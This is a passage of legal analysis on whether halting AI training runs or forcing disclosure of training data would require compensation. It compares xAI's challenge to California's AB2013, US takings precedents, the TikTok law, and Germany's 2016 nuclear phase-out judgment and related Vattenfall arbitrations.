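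Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, without deciding whether disclosure can be a taking. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets might be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any trade secrets of its own. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries of their training data by then. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks that if California accepts those summaries, xAI would probably have to show that its own summary would reveal more.

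The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The judges are deciding only whether to block the law temporarily. Until they decide, the case in Bernal's court is on hold and developers must still publish their summaries. California says xAI has not yet named a secret it would have to reveal, and xAI replies that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals. The company also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech, so it could win the appeal without a ruling on property.

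### Monsanto and the tobacco formulas

Both sides in the xAI case rely on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court first held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data that it needed to register its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then proposed to use the data to assess competitors' products and to publish some of it.

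The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before 1972, Congress had given no assurance of secrecy, so the company had no protected expectation. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed secrecy, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the EPA use and publish the data. A company that submitted data after that accepted the new terms in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

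The 1978 law also required a competitor that relied on Monsanto's data to offer compensation. If the two companies could not agree on the amount, an arbitrator would set it. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to use this procedure first and could sue the government afterwards for any shortfall. Because compensation was available, the Court would not block the law. Musser recommends that AI legislators copy the scheme. Congress could adapt it to a training halt by creating a board to value developers' losses, which would make a court less likely to suspend the halt while the parties argued about money.

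In a footnote, the Court limited what the owner of a trade secret can claim. If published data reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and sales fall, the company cannot treat the lost sales as a taking of its trade secret, because customers left after learning more about the product. On that reasoning, a developer could not claim compensation merely because an international body published evidence that its model was dangerous and customers left. It might have a claim if the publication also showed rivals how to build the model.

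The law is less clear on how far a government can make disclosure a condition of doing business. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court declined to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit comparable to permission to sell pesticides, and observed that raisins are not dangerous. Advanced AI seems closer to pesticides, at least if a licensing law treats it as hazardous. But a developer would object that before that law, training a model required no permission.

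*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the only case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if it thought this might reduce risks to health. Publication would have revealed formulas the companies had guarded for decades, and the law gave them no compensation. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled two to one for the companies. In a passage that xAI quotes, the court wrote that a state wishing to destroy valuable trade secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

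*Reilly* would help a halted developer less than it helps xAI. Massachusetts wanted the formulas because the information might prove useful, whereas a government that halts training would say the training itself is dangerous. The decision also does not bind courts outside the First Circuit, and its two-judge majority was split on the reasoning. The Ninth Circuit was less receptive to such a claim in 2025, when it rejected drug makers' takings challenge to an Oregon price-reporting law that has officials decide case by case whether the public interest requires them to publish a secret. *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports the drug makers' request that the Supreme Court review that decision.

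### Chips, leases and monitoring equipment

A developer's chips are ordinary personal property, and a halt alone does not take them. There could be a taking, however, if the government put its own equipment in the data centre to check that training had stopped. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law made landlords allow a cable company to attach small boxes and wires to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. It distinguished such occupations from rules that make landlords install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors. A government could therefore probably avoid liability by requiring developers to buy and own the monitoring devices. Even if a developer won, it might receive very little, since Loretto's compensation was one dollar.

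A lease on a data centre is property too. During the Second World War, the army took over part of a warehouse that General Motors was renting, and the Supreme Court held in 1945 that the company was entitled to compensation as the tenant. The award had to reflect the rent a temporary occupier would pay for a building that the tenant first had to clear out. If the government requisitioned a developer's leased data centre, the developer could make the same claim. A halt on training leaves the developer in possession of the data centre, where it can still run existing models or, if the lease permits, sublet the space. The government has therefore not taken the lease, even though the rent may become a heavy burden.

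### Model parameters and trade secrets

The weights, or parameters, of a finished model may be the developer's most valuable asset, but the law protects them in only a few ways. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and courts might not treat even valid patents as property under the Takings Clause. Developers therefore rely on trade secrecy. A company that has published its weights has given up that protection for them, though it may still own other secrets, such as how it prepared the data.

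An order to hand the weights to a government agency would give the developer a reasonable takings claim, especially if the agency used them or passed them to a competitor. An order to delete every copy would destroy the asset, and the government would probably have to rely on one of the defences for dangerous property or emergencies. Under a halt, the developer keeps the files and can still keep them secret.

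Disclosure therefore destroys a trade secret, while a halt on training leaves it intact. Once a developer has published its method for selecting training data, every rival can use it, and no court order can make the method secret again. A halted developer can still apply its secrets to models that the order does not cover, license them where the law allows, and sue an employee who leaks them.

The developer's best reply is that a secret it cannot use is worth little. xAI quotes a 1961 Ninth Circuit decision that defines property in a trade secret as the power to use it "to the exclusion of the world". A halt suspends some uses of the secret but leaves the developer's right to exclude others, which *Monsanto* treated as the central right. The secret may still lose its value over time, because trade-secret law does not stop rivals from discovering the same method independently. The developer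 would have to claim that loss under *Penn Central*.

Enforcing a halt could still expose secrets, because inspectors might need to see the developer's computing logs or code. Showing these to officials who must keep them confidential does not by itself destroy the secrets, but a leak would. The United States faced this problem when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private chemical plants. A 1998 implementing law lets owners sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for takings caused by the inspectors. The same arrangement could work for an AI treaty, with the government paying for takings by an international body that an American company could not easily sue.

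### Licences and the unfinished run

A government licence usually gives its holder little property protection against the government that issued it. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), federal officials had suspended and then revoked a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles. The Federal Circuit found no taking, because the company's expectation of selling the rifles in the United States came from the permits and remained subject to federal control. If Congress introduced licences for training, a court would probably find no taking when one was revoked, unless the government had promised not to revoke it. Private licences, such as the right to train on a publisher's archive, are contract rights, so under *Omnia* a claim that a halt had made them useless would usually fail.

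An unfinished training run is hard to classify because it is mostly an activity. The developer has a saved copy of the parameters and some contracts for computing time, which are property. It also has a plan to continue, which probably is not property, since the Supreme Court held in *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999) that property includes a business's assets but not the activity of doing business and making a profit.

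*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) suggests how a court would treat the saved copy. Federal law banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those in artefacts that traders had lawfully acquired before the ban. The traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them, and the Supreme Court found no taking. It considered lost future profits a weak basis for a claim when the owner keeps the object. A developer could answer that a half-trained model might have no use if nobody may finish it, unlike an artefact that people can still enjoy.

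### TikTok

TikTok argued that Congress had taken a whole business. A law passed in April 2024 barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app starting in January 2025 unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok and ByteDance said the law would permanently shut down their American operations. They said that a lawful sale was impossible in the time allowed, and that any sale they did manage would be at a fire-sale price, so the owners would never receive just compensation.

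The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected TikTok's takings claim in December 2024. TikTok had relied on the rule for total losses, but the court found that the loss was not total because ByteDance could sell the American business or spin off TikTok worldwide. TikTok argued that a sale was impracticable, partly because China restricted the export of its recommendation algorithm. The court attributed that obstacle to China rather than to the American law, reasoning that a foreign government could otherwise make an American security law unconstitutional by blocking a sale. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free-speech claim.

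If a developer could resume training after meeting a safety standard, the government could use this reasoning to argue that the developer had not lost everything. A permanent ban on all training above a threshold would be harder to defend, since no buyer could lawfully finish the model either. The government could not rely on the court's point about China to blame an international body for a halt. China had obstructed an exit that Congress left open, whereas an American halt based on an international finding would still be an American restriction.

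### The plan to take half the stock

Senator Sanders has also proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI companies, which he describes as a one-time 50 percent tax. He argues that the companies built their models on the collective knowledge of humanity, mostly without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in June 2026, calls this an outright taking. The post argues that stock is private property and that the government cannot avoid paying for it by leaving the owners the other half. It cites *Loretto*, in which the Court found a taking even though the cable company used only a small part of the roof.

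The harder question is whether the plan is a tax. Even heavy taxes are not normally takings, and the post accepts that the boundary can be unclear. It considers the Sanders plan a taking because the government would acquire control of the companies as well as revenue. If that were a tax, it argues, officials could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. This seems right for a transfer of voting shares, but a cash tax on the companies' profits would be much harder to challenge as a taking.

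The difference between taking shares and halting training can look arbitrary to a shareholder. If the government took half of a company's shares, it would owe their market value even if the company went on training as before. Yet it might owe nothing for an order to stop training, even one that wiped out more than half of the company's market value.

A government might also order a halt and offer to lift it in exchange for shares. The Supreme Court restricts such bargains in land-use cases. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple rebuild their beach house only if they allowed the public to walk across their land. The Court held that the state had to pay for that access, because the condition had too little to do with any harm the new house would cause. Courts have not settled whether the rule extends beyond land. If a court applied it to AI,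 the government would have to explain how owning part of a company would make that company's training runs safer.

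## Germany's nuclear phase-out in the Constitutional Court

In 2011 Germany closed eight nuclear reactors and set closing dates for its other nine, eight months after a law had extended the lives of all seventeen. Parliament was reacting to the Fukushima accident, although hardly anyone thought the accident had revealed a new danger in German reactors. Three energy companies challenged the closures in the Federal Constitutional Court, which can review statutes against Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. The court mainly asked whether the law was proportionate, so it could uphold the closures and still require a remedy for some of the losses. American courts instead ask whether the government has taken property, and an owner who loses on that point usually gets nothing.

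### From the 2002 allowances to the 2011 closures

German nuclear operators originally held licences with no end date. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, the state could revoke a licence on certain grounds but generally had to pay compensation. The government that took office in 1998 wanted to end nuclear power and negotiated with the companies, partly to avoid lawsuits over compensation. The two sides signed an agreement in June 2001, which the Bundesverfassungsgericht sets out in the full German text of its later judgment, *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016).

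Each reactor received a fixed allowance of electricity it could generate from January 1, 2000. The negotiators assumed a working life of 32 years, long enough for the owner to recover its investment and make a reasonable profit. They multiplied the years a reactor had left by its average annual output in its five best years of the 1990s, raised by 5.5 percent. Krümmel, a reactor near Hamburg that had started commercial operation in March 1984, had about 16 years left and received 158 terawatt-hours (TWh). A large reactor produces roughly 10 TWh a year. Companies could move allowances from older reactors to newer ones, and a reactor had to close once its allowance ran out. Parliament put the agreement into law in 2002 without setting closing dates.

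RWE's plant at Mülheim-Kärlich had run for only 13 months before a court cancelled its permit, and RWE was suing the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages. RWE dropped the lawsuit and its application for a new licence in return for a separate allowance of 107 TWh to use at other reactors.

The government elected in 2009 still planned to end nuclear power but wanted to rely on it for longer as a "bridging technology". A law of December 8, 2010 allowed the reactors to generate another 1,804 TWh of electricity. This extended operation by eight years for reactors that had started by 1980 and by 14 years for newer ones, or 12 years on average.

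The Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011. Five days later the federal environment ministry told the state regulators that the seven oldest reactors would go offline for three months of safety checks. This "moratorium" relied on administrative orders, and a court in Hesse later held that the orders against RWE's two Biblis reactors were unlawful, partly because the regulator had not given the company a formal hearing.

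In May, the Reactor Safety Commission, a group of nuclear engineers, judged a comparable tsunami practically impossible in Germany and found that German reactors had more robust power supplies than Fukushima's. The same month, an Ethics Commission appointed by the government concluded that the risks of nuclear power were the same after Fukushima but that people saw them differently. It recommended closing the reactors within a decade.

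The new law took effect on August 6, 2011. It cancelled the 2010 allowances, ended the operation of eight reactors that day, and set closing dates between 2015 and 2022 for the rest. The 2002 allowances remained in force, but a reactor now had to close on its date even if it had not used them up. The law provided no compensation.

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall sued. In *Der Atomausstieg ist verfassungskonform und lässt an den Kohleausstieg denken* (2016), the solar-energy association DGS put the value of their claim for the cancelled extension at about €19 billion. EnBW, the fourth large operator, was publicly owned and did not join them.

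### Why Vattenfall could sue

Vattenfall's German nuclear company belonged, through a chain of subsidiaries, to the Swedish state. Companies that the German state controls cannot normally bring a constitutional complaint, because the state has to respect fundamental rights and cannot also claim them against itself. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) reasoned that this objection does not apply to a foreign state, which has no duty to guarantee fundamental rights in Germany. But it also acknowledged, as an argument against Vattenfall, that the right to property protects private people and there were none behind the company.

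The court let Vattenfall sue "as an exception" because of EU law. A company from one member state, even a state-owned one, has the right to establish a business in another as long as it operates for profit. Without a constitutional complaint, Vattenfall would have had no remedy against a statute that forced it to close a reactor, while its private competitors would have had one.

Private AI developers with German subsidiaries would not need this exception. A German data-centre company owned directly by a Gulf state's investment fund might need it, but would find it harder to obtain than Vattenfall did because it could not rely on the same EU right.

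### Licences, allowances and reactors

The companies claimed several kinds of property, including their operating licences. The court held that a nuclear licence is not property in itself. German constitutional law protects a right granted by the state as property only if it resembles ownership, meaning the holder can dispose of it to some extent and has earned it in significant part through its own effort or spending. A nuclear licence, which permits a dangerous activity that the law otherwise forbids, has neither feature.

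E.ON had argued that its licences were inseparable from the billions it had invested in the reactors. The court instead protected that investment through the companies' ownership of the sites and reactors, because the constitution protects the use of property as well as its possession. Neither the licences nor the electricity allowances were separate property, but the allowances shared in the reactors' protection because they determined how much an owner could still use a reactor.

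On this reasoning, a developer that loses a training licence in Germany should base its claim on the data centre, the chips and any rights it has in the model. The American rifle importer in *Mitchell Arms* also failed to establish property in a permit, but had no comparable way to include the lost permission in its claim. However, if public law already restricts the use of property when the owner acquires it, the German constitution in principle protects only the uses the law allows at that time. A developer would therefore start with a stronger claim for a data centre built before any licensing law than for one built under a law that requires permission for every large training run.

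### Why the closures were not an expropriation

The companies mainly argued that Germany had expropriated them. Under Article 14 of the Basic Law, a statute that expropriates must provide for compensation. The 2011 law did not, so it was unconstitutional if it expropriated the companies. E.ON argued that an owner suffers the same loss whether or not the state acquires the property. The court's earlier decisions were inconsistent on this point. In several, it had said that an expropriation does not require the state to acquire anything, but in 2001 it had said the opposite.

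The Federal Constitutional Court decided that an expropriation must transfer a property right from its owner to the state or to someone else, for a public purpose. The closures were not an expropriation because they transferred nothing. The companies still owned their reactors, and no one else could use the cancelled allowances.

The judges gave practical reasons for this narrow definition. German law had come to treat many things as property, including patents, shares and a tenant's possession of a flat, and parliament needed room to regulate them without paying compensation every time. The judges also observed that when the state removes property it does not want for itself, it usually does so because the property burdens the public, as with confiscated goods or banned dog breeds. A restriction on use is therefore not an expropriation, even if it makes the property worthless. Under the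 American rule in *Lucas*, by contrast, a restriction that makes land worthless is a taking.

A German halt that left a developer with its chips and files would not be an expropriation, however large the loss. An order to hand over the parameters to a government laboratory probably would be one, if parameters count as property. An order to delete them would not, because the state would acquire nothing. However, the court said that parliament must consider with particular care whether removing property in this way is acceptable without compensation. Parliament must also consider how far the owner is responsible for the reason for the removal, which could count against a developer that had lost control of its own model.

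### What proportionality requires

The court classified the 2011 law as one that determines the "content and limits" of property, because it was not an expropriation. Parliament can usually pass such laws without compensating owners. But the law must pursue a legitimate aim by suitable means, and it is allowed only if no equally effective measure would restrict owners less. The burden on owners must also be reasonable given the public benefit, and the law must treat comparable owners equally and respect their legitimate expectations.

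Under this test, Parliament should first try to make the burden reasonable through exceptions or a transition period. If that is not possible and the public interest still justifies the law, compensation can make an otherwise disproportionate restriction constitutional. An owner has to challenge a disproportionate law itself rather than accept it and claim compensation, which an American owner could do in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer in Germany that waited for the halt to end and then claimed compensation could find that it had pursued the wrong remedy.

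The companies argued that closing German reactors was not even a suitable way to reduce risk, because it would encourage neighbouring countries to keep reactors near the border running. The court replied that suitability depends mainly on the effect within Germany. A halted AI developer would probably argue that its foreign rivals would go on training and the danger would remain. The court's reply fits AI less well, because closing a German reactor removes that reactor's risk, while stopping a German training run may do little for German safety if a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. A treaty that also stopped the rivals would help the government answer this argument more than any scientific report.

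### The cancelled extension, and a danger that was not new

The court held that Germany could cancel the 2010 allowances without payment, although they were nearly twice as large as what the companies still had left from 2002. The companies had done nothing to earn them. Parliament had granted them for reasons of energy, climate and economic policy, and had not thought that the constitution required it to extend the reactors' lives. The extension had also been in force for only three months when the moratorium began, too short for the companies to have reorganised their businesses around it. The court weighed these weak interests against the public's interest in having each reactor shut down 12 years earlier, on average.

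The companies argued that the reversal was irrational because Parliament had accepted the risk in December and rejected it the following summer, with no new facts about German reactors in between. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that there were no new findings of danger but did not consider the reversal irrational. It reasoned that whether to allow a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision, which can depend on what risks society is willing to accept, especially where an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage. Parliament could therefore respond to an event that had only made people more aware of a known risk.

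The companies also complained that parliament had acted hastily and without properly investigating the facts. The court held that the Basic Law requires the resulting law to be constitutional but imposes no separate duty on parliament to investigate facts or give reasons before it legislates.

Under the Constitutional Court's ruling, Parliament needed no expert finding, national or international, to close the reactors. The government had commissioned two reports, and neither said that German reactors had become more dangerous. The ruling is the strongest authority so far for a state that halts AI training on its own judgment. It also weakens the argument that a government must wait for an international body to confirm the danger.

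The court still required a serious interference with fundamental rights to have weighty public reasons, based on realistically recognisable dangers and not on fear alone. Where parliament also destroys the value of protected investments, a wish to follow public opinion will often not be enough to justify a sudden change of policy. Germany met this standard because everyone agreed that a reactor carries some residual risk of a catastrophic accident, and one had just happened at Fukushima.

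An AI developer could accept that principle and still dispute the risk. No training run has caused a disaster on that scale, and experts disagree about how likely one is. An international finding could help a government by establishing that the danger is realistic, which Germany did not have to prove for nuclear power. A well-supported assessment of an already known risk would be enough.

The moratorium shows that the legal limits on a halt depend on who orders it. Parliament had wide discretion, but the regulator in Hesse had to follow the procedure and meet the conditions of an existing statute, and it lost in court. An agency that stops a training run under a general safety law would be closer to the regulator's position. It might need the finding as evidence that the statutory conditions were met, and it would still have to give the developer a chance to respond.

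### The allowances that two companies could not use

Although the 2002 and 2010 allowances both existed only because parliament had granted them, the court protected the 2002 allowances much more strongly because of their purpose. Before 2002 the companies could indefinitely use the reactors they had paid for. The 2002 law ended that unlimited use and, to keep the phase-out proportionate, gave the companies allowances so that they could recover their investment and earn a reasonable profit. Decades of public subsidies for nuclear power did not weaken this protection, although the court accepted that subsidies can give parliament more freedom to regulate.

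The allowances also belonged to a transitional arrangement, a promise that old rights will continue for a limited time after the law changes. The government had assured the companies that they could operate undisturbed for the remaining period. Parliament may end such an arrangement early only if it expects that keeping the promise would seriously harm important public interests. A new political assessment of the same risk is not enough.

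Two companies could not use all of the allowances parliament had promised them. Vattenfall would lose about 46 TWh, 30 percent of its original allowance and about two-thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010. This was mainly because the Krümmel reactor had to close after 27 years, the only reactor to fall well short of the 32 years on which the agreement was based. RWE would lose between 36 and 42 TWh, mostly from the allowance it had accepted for dropping its lawsuit over Mülheim-Kärlich.

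E.ON, by contrast, could use its whole allowance and would have had capacity for at least 35 TWh more. EnBW also had surplus capacity. Vattenfall and RWE could have tried to sell their unused allowances to E.ON and EnBW, but two buyers with limited capacity could have dictated the price. The court did not consider such sales a reasonable solution.

The government could not explain why Krümmel had to close in the first group. It did not identify a particular safety defect, and the court did not accept that a higher number of reported incidents in reactors of the same type could take the place of one. The lack of specific evidence hurt the state only in this part of the judgment. Parliament could phase out nuclear power without new evidence, but it needed a good reason to treat one company's reactor worse than its competitors' reactors.

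The court also rejected the objection that Vattenfall had caused its own shortfall because Krümmel had been out of operation for long periods before 2011. The 2002 law had limited the quantity of electricity but set no deadline for producing it, so the owner was free to take its time. A developer that paused a licensed training run for its own safety checks could make the same argument if a later law set a deadline it could no longer meet.

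Keeping the promise to both companies would have required little extra generation. Together they stood to lose 81 to 88 TWh, or about eight and a half reactor-years of output, out of about 262 reactor-years in all the 2002 allowances. Parliament could have avoided this loss by arranging the closing dates differently, without moving the final date. The court found the burden on the companies unreasonable and their treatment unequal.

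### Money spent in reliance on the extension

Germany could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity, but it had to take into account what companies had spent because of the extension. These were *frustrated investments*, money spent in reliance on a law and made worthless when that law changed. The companies could reasonably take parliament's recent decision to keep nuclear power for longer as encouragement to invest. They did not have to expect the same parliament to reverse itself before the next election.

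The court protected investments for only a short period, from October 28, 2010, when the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for the extension, to March 16, 2011, the date of the ministry's letter about the moratorium. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), instead starts the period on December 8, 2010, the date of the statute. Anyone who invested before the vote, relying on the 2009 coalition agreement that announced the extension or on the introduction of the bill in September 2010, did so at their own risk. After the vote, investors could rely on the extension even though lawyers were already disputing whether it was constitutional, because people may rely on a statute until the court strikes it down.

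E.ON and RWE gave examples of spending on particular reactors. They said RWE's Biblis A would have closed in mid-2011 without further upgrades if the extension had not become law. The court did not calculate any company's compensation and left the details to parliament. It excluded payments that the companies had made into a climate fund under a contract linked to the extension, because recovering them depended first on the contract. It also ruled that a company that received a remedy for its unused 2002 allowances could not claim again for investments it had made to use them.

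Allied-General, the owner of the Barnwell plant, would have done little better under this rule. American officials had encouraged it to build for years, but the German court protected reliance on a parliamentary vote and gave no weight to an earlier political announcement. In Germany, the vote created a claim even though parliament had not promised that the law would last, whereas the American judges looked for a specific commitment or a contract.

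The judgment left the whole closure schedule in force and gave parliament until June 30, 2018 to correct the defects. Parliament could extend some reactors' lives, guarantee that unused allowances could be sold on reasonable terms, or pay compensation. Compensation for the allowances had to be appropriate but could be less than their full value. In the Bundesumweltministerium's *Hendricks* (2016), environment minister Barbara Hendricks welcomed the result and said the companies' demands for billions were no longer at issue. She was right about the largest claim, which concerned the cancelled extension, but the smaller claims lasted almost five more years.

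### The repair law that never took effect

In a law of July 10, 2018, Parliament chose to offer compensation for unused 2002 allowances and for frustrated investments. Because payments to companies can break the EU's rules on state aid, the law was to take effect only once the European Commission approved it or stated "in a binding manner" that no approval was necessary.

Germany contacted the Commission informally but never formally notified it. Officials in the Commission's competition department replied in a letter that they did not think a notification was necessary. The environment ministry then announced in the official gazette that the Commission had issued a binding statement and that the law was in force. Vattenfall disagreed and went back to the Constitutional Court.

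The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) held that the law had never entered into force, because the Commission's letter was not binding, as the law required. The Commission's own guidelines described letters of this kind as informal and non-binding, and an EU court had confirmed in 2019 that this one did not bind the Commission. The ministry's announcement could not bring the law into force, because it only recorded, wrongly, that the condition had been met. The judges would not stretch "binding" to cover an expressly non-binding letter, since people must be able to tell when a law begins to apply to them.

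The scheme for unused allowances would have failed anyway. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), a company had to try to sell its allowances on "adequate" terms before it could claim compensation, but could not know in advance which terms the state would consider adequate. It therefore risked getting nothing if it refused a poor offer. The payments for frustrated investments fell as well, although nobody had challenged them, because they were in the same law. Verfassungsblog's *Vermeidbar und vorhersagbar* (2020) called the defeat avoidable and predictable. Germany and the companies settled in 2021, ten years after the closures.

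The order is also useful to a parliament that wants an AI halt to depend on an international finding. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in principle that a law can take effect when an outside body acts. But parliament may not leave the decision to an arbitrary third party, and the condition must be clear. The Commission qualified because EU law made it responsible for state aid and set the criteria for its decision.

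A German law that took effect when a treaty body certified that models had crossed a defined threshold might satisfy this test. A law would be harder to defend if it left the body free to decide, without criteria, when AI had become too dangerous. A recommendation or a letter from the body's staff would not bring the law into force if the law required a binding finding, and a developer could then ignore the halt. Parliament could avoid the problem by passing a law that takes effect on a fixed date and requires a German regulator to consider international findings. The regulator would then have to justify each halt itself.

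### An AI licensing law that parliament soon reverses

Suppose Germany passed a law that allowed training runs above a certain size for the next ten years, then repealed it eight months later after an accident abroad. A developer could not claim the value of ten years of training, because the permission, like the 2010 extension, would be a recent political grant. It would not matter much whether the accident had revealed anything new about the developer's own models.

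A developer could claim for investments made between the parliamentary vote and the first clear official warning. Chips bought before the vote, when ministers had only promised the law, would not qualify, and neither would chips bought after the warning. The developer would also have to prove that the repeal had made the investment worthless. This would be harder than it was for the nuclear companies, because a safety upgrade to a closed reactor has no other use, while a developer can sell its chips or run existing models on them.

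The money spent on electricity and staff for an abandoned run is a more obvious loss, but it may not qualify for compensation. The court protected investments in property and its use, so the developer would have to show that the spending had created property, such as a half-trained model protected as a trade secret. No German court has decided whether such a model would count as property.

A developer that was already training before Germany regulated the field would have a different argument, because the halt would end an activity that had been lawful without special permission. The 2002 law similarly ended the lawful operation of the reactors. Parliament might need to offer a transition period to keep the halt proportionate. This period could be much shorter than the one for nuclear power, because chips lose their value within a few years, while reactors are meant to last for decades. Letting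 companies finish runs already in progress might be enough, if that did not defeat the purpose of the halt.

Once parliament had promised to let current runs finish, it would be difficult to withdraw the promise. If it stopped the runs halfway because the public had become more worried, the court's reasoning on the 2002 allowances suggests that it would have to compensate the developers or let them finish. The state would have a much better case for stopping early if an international body had since found that runs of this kind were likely to cause serious harm, but it might still have to pay. The court required compensation for frustrated investments even though it considered the reasons for leaving nuclear power of paramount importance.

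## Vattenfall's two arbitrations against Germany

While the Constitutional Court was considering the nuclear phase-out, Vattenfall was also suing Germany before an international tribunal over the same closures. Vattenfall and E.ON each owned half of the Krümmel reactor, but E.ON could not bring such a claim because it was a German company. Vattenfall had already brought one arbitration against Germany, over a coal-fired power station in Hamburg. Germany settled both cases, giving Vattenfall a looser permit in the first and €1.425 billion in the second, so no tribunal ruled on whether Germany had broken its treaty obligations.

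### The Energy Charter Treaty

Both claims relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in the energy sector and has been in force since 1998. Article 10 requires a state to treat investors from other member states fairly and equitably, keep its commitments to them, and avoid harming their investments by unreasonable or discriminatory measures. Article 13 requires prompt payment for expropriation, including indirect expropriation. Each state consents in advance to arbitration under Article 26. A local company can bring a claim if a foreign investor controls it, so Vattenfall's German subsidiaries could join the claims.

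An AI developer could not use the Energy Charter Treaty to claim compensation for a halted training run, though it might be able to claim for a power station it had built to supply its data centre. The disputes still matter to AI companies because many other investment treaties contain similar promises.

### The coal plant at Moorburg

Vattenfall first planned a power station with one generating unit at Moorburg, a site on the River Elbe in Hamburg's port, at a cost of about €700 million. According to Vattenfall's *Request for Arbitration* (2009), the city encouraged the company to build two units so that the station could heat more homes. Rebecca Kresse of the *Hamburger Abendblatt* confirmed that a senior environment official had proposed the larger station in a 2005 letter. Vattenfall's board approved a budget of €1.8 billion in 2006.

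The company needed the city's permission to cool the station with water from the Elbe, and applied to take up to 64.4 cubic metres a second. The water would flow back into the river several degrees warmer. In November 2007, after months of negotiation, Vattenfall promised to return the water at a lower temperature, supply more heat and install equipment to capture the station's carbon dioxide. On the same day, the city issued a preliminary building permit, in which it said that the project would very probably meet the legal requirements. Vattenfall then made commitments to its contractors. But *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration* (Bernasconi, 2009) points out that the agreement depended on the final permit.

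The Green Party campaigned in Hamburg's February 2008 election on a promise to stop the station. It joined the new government, and one of its leaders, Anja Hajduk, took charge of the environment authority. Vattenfall went to court in April to force a decision. Hajduk approved the station on September 30, saying she had no legal power to stop it but would sharply limit its cooling water. She expected the limits to keep the station below full power on 250 days a year, according to DW's *Green Light for New Coal Plant Riles Germany's Greens* (2008).

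The final permit tied the amount of cooling water to the river's flow, set stricter limits on temperature and oxygen than the 2007 agreement, and doubled the time for testing a new fish ladder to two years. Vattenfall estimated it would lose about 45 percent of the station's annual output. In March 2009 it filed a claim for about €1.4 billion. It alleged that the city had delayed the permits by nine months for political reasons, broken the 2007 agreement, and drawn up the new limits within days without giving the company a fair hearing. It also argued that the delay and the limits together amounted to indirect expropriation.

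The expropriation claim looks weak, because a station that can sell more than half of its electricity has not lost substantially all of its value. The unfair treatment claim was stronger, because the city had negotiated specific terms, allowed construction to begin, and then imposed different terms after a change of government. An AI developer would have a similar argument if a regulator agreed on safety conditions for a training run, let it begin, and then tightened the conditions after an election.

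### Climate reports and water rules

Climate findings influenced the politics of the dispute but do not seem to have been part of the city's legal case. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a series of major reports. Vattenfall said that these had alarmed the public, and that Hajduk's Christian Democrat predecessor then made tougher demands. He told the company to supply a local copper producer with electricity so that the producer would give up its own planned power station. The city's later demand for carbon capture also concerned the climate, but Vattenfall accepted it in the 2007 agreement and did not allege that it breached the treaty.

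The city defended the disputed limits on cooling water by citing the EU's Water Framework Directive, which required member states to meet certain water quality standards by 2015. Bernasconi, whose paper Greenpeace Germany commissioned, was particularly troubled that an investor could challenge a measure that seemed to carry out EU law. She feared that investors would challenge measures taken under future climate agreements in the same way.

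This defence was weak because the directive dated from 2000, so the city already knew about it when it signed the 2007 agreement. Vattenfall could ask why the city had accepted terms it later considered incompatible with the directive. A government would face the same question if it approved a training run after an international body had published a warning, then halted the run because of that warning. It would be in a better position if the warning came after the approval.

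### What Hamburg conceded

The two sides suspended the arbitration in March 2010 and settled in August. In March 2011 the tribunal recorded their agreement in ICSID's *Award* (2011) without deciding any of the claims. Hamburg had issued a new water permit and released Vattenfall from its promises to build district-heating pipelines and a cooler for the discharged water. The agreement did not provide for any payment to Vattenfall. Germany admitted no liability, and each side paid its own lawyers.

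The concession on water was probably substantial. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology describe a main cooling flow of 64.4 cubic metres a second, the amount Vattenfall had originally requested. The station could also use a cooling tower, and its permit still set oxygen standards where the water returned to the river.

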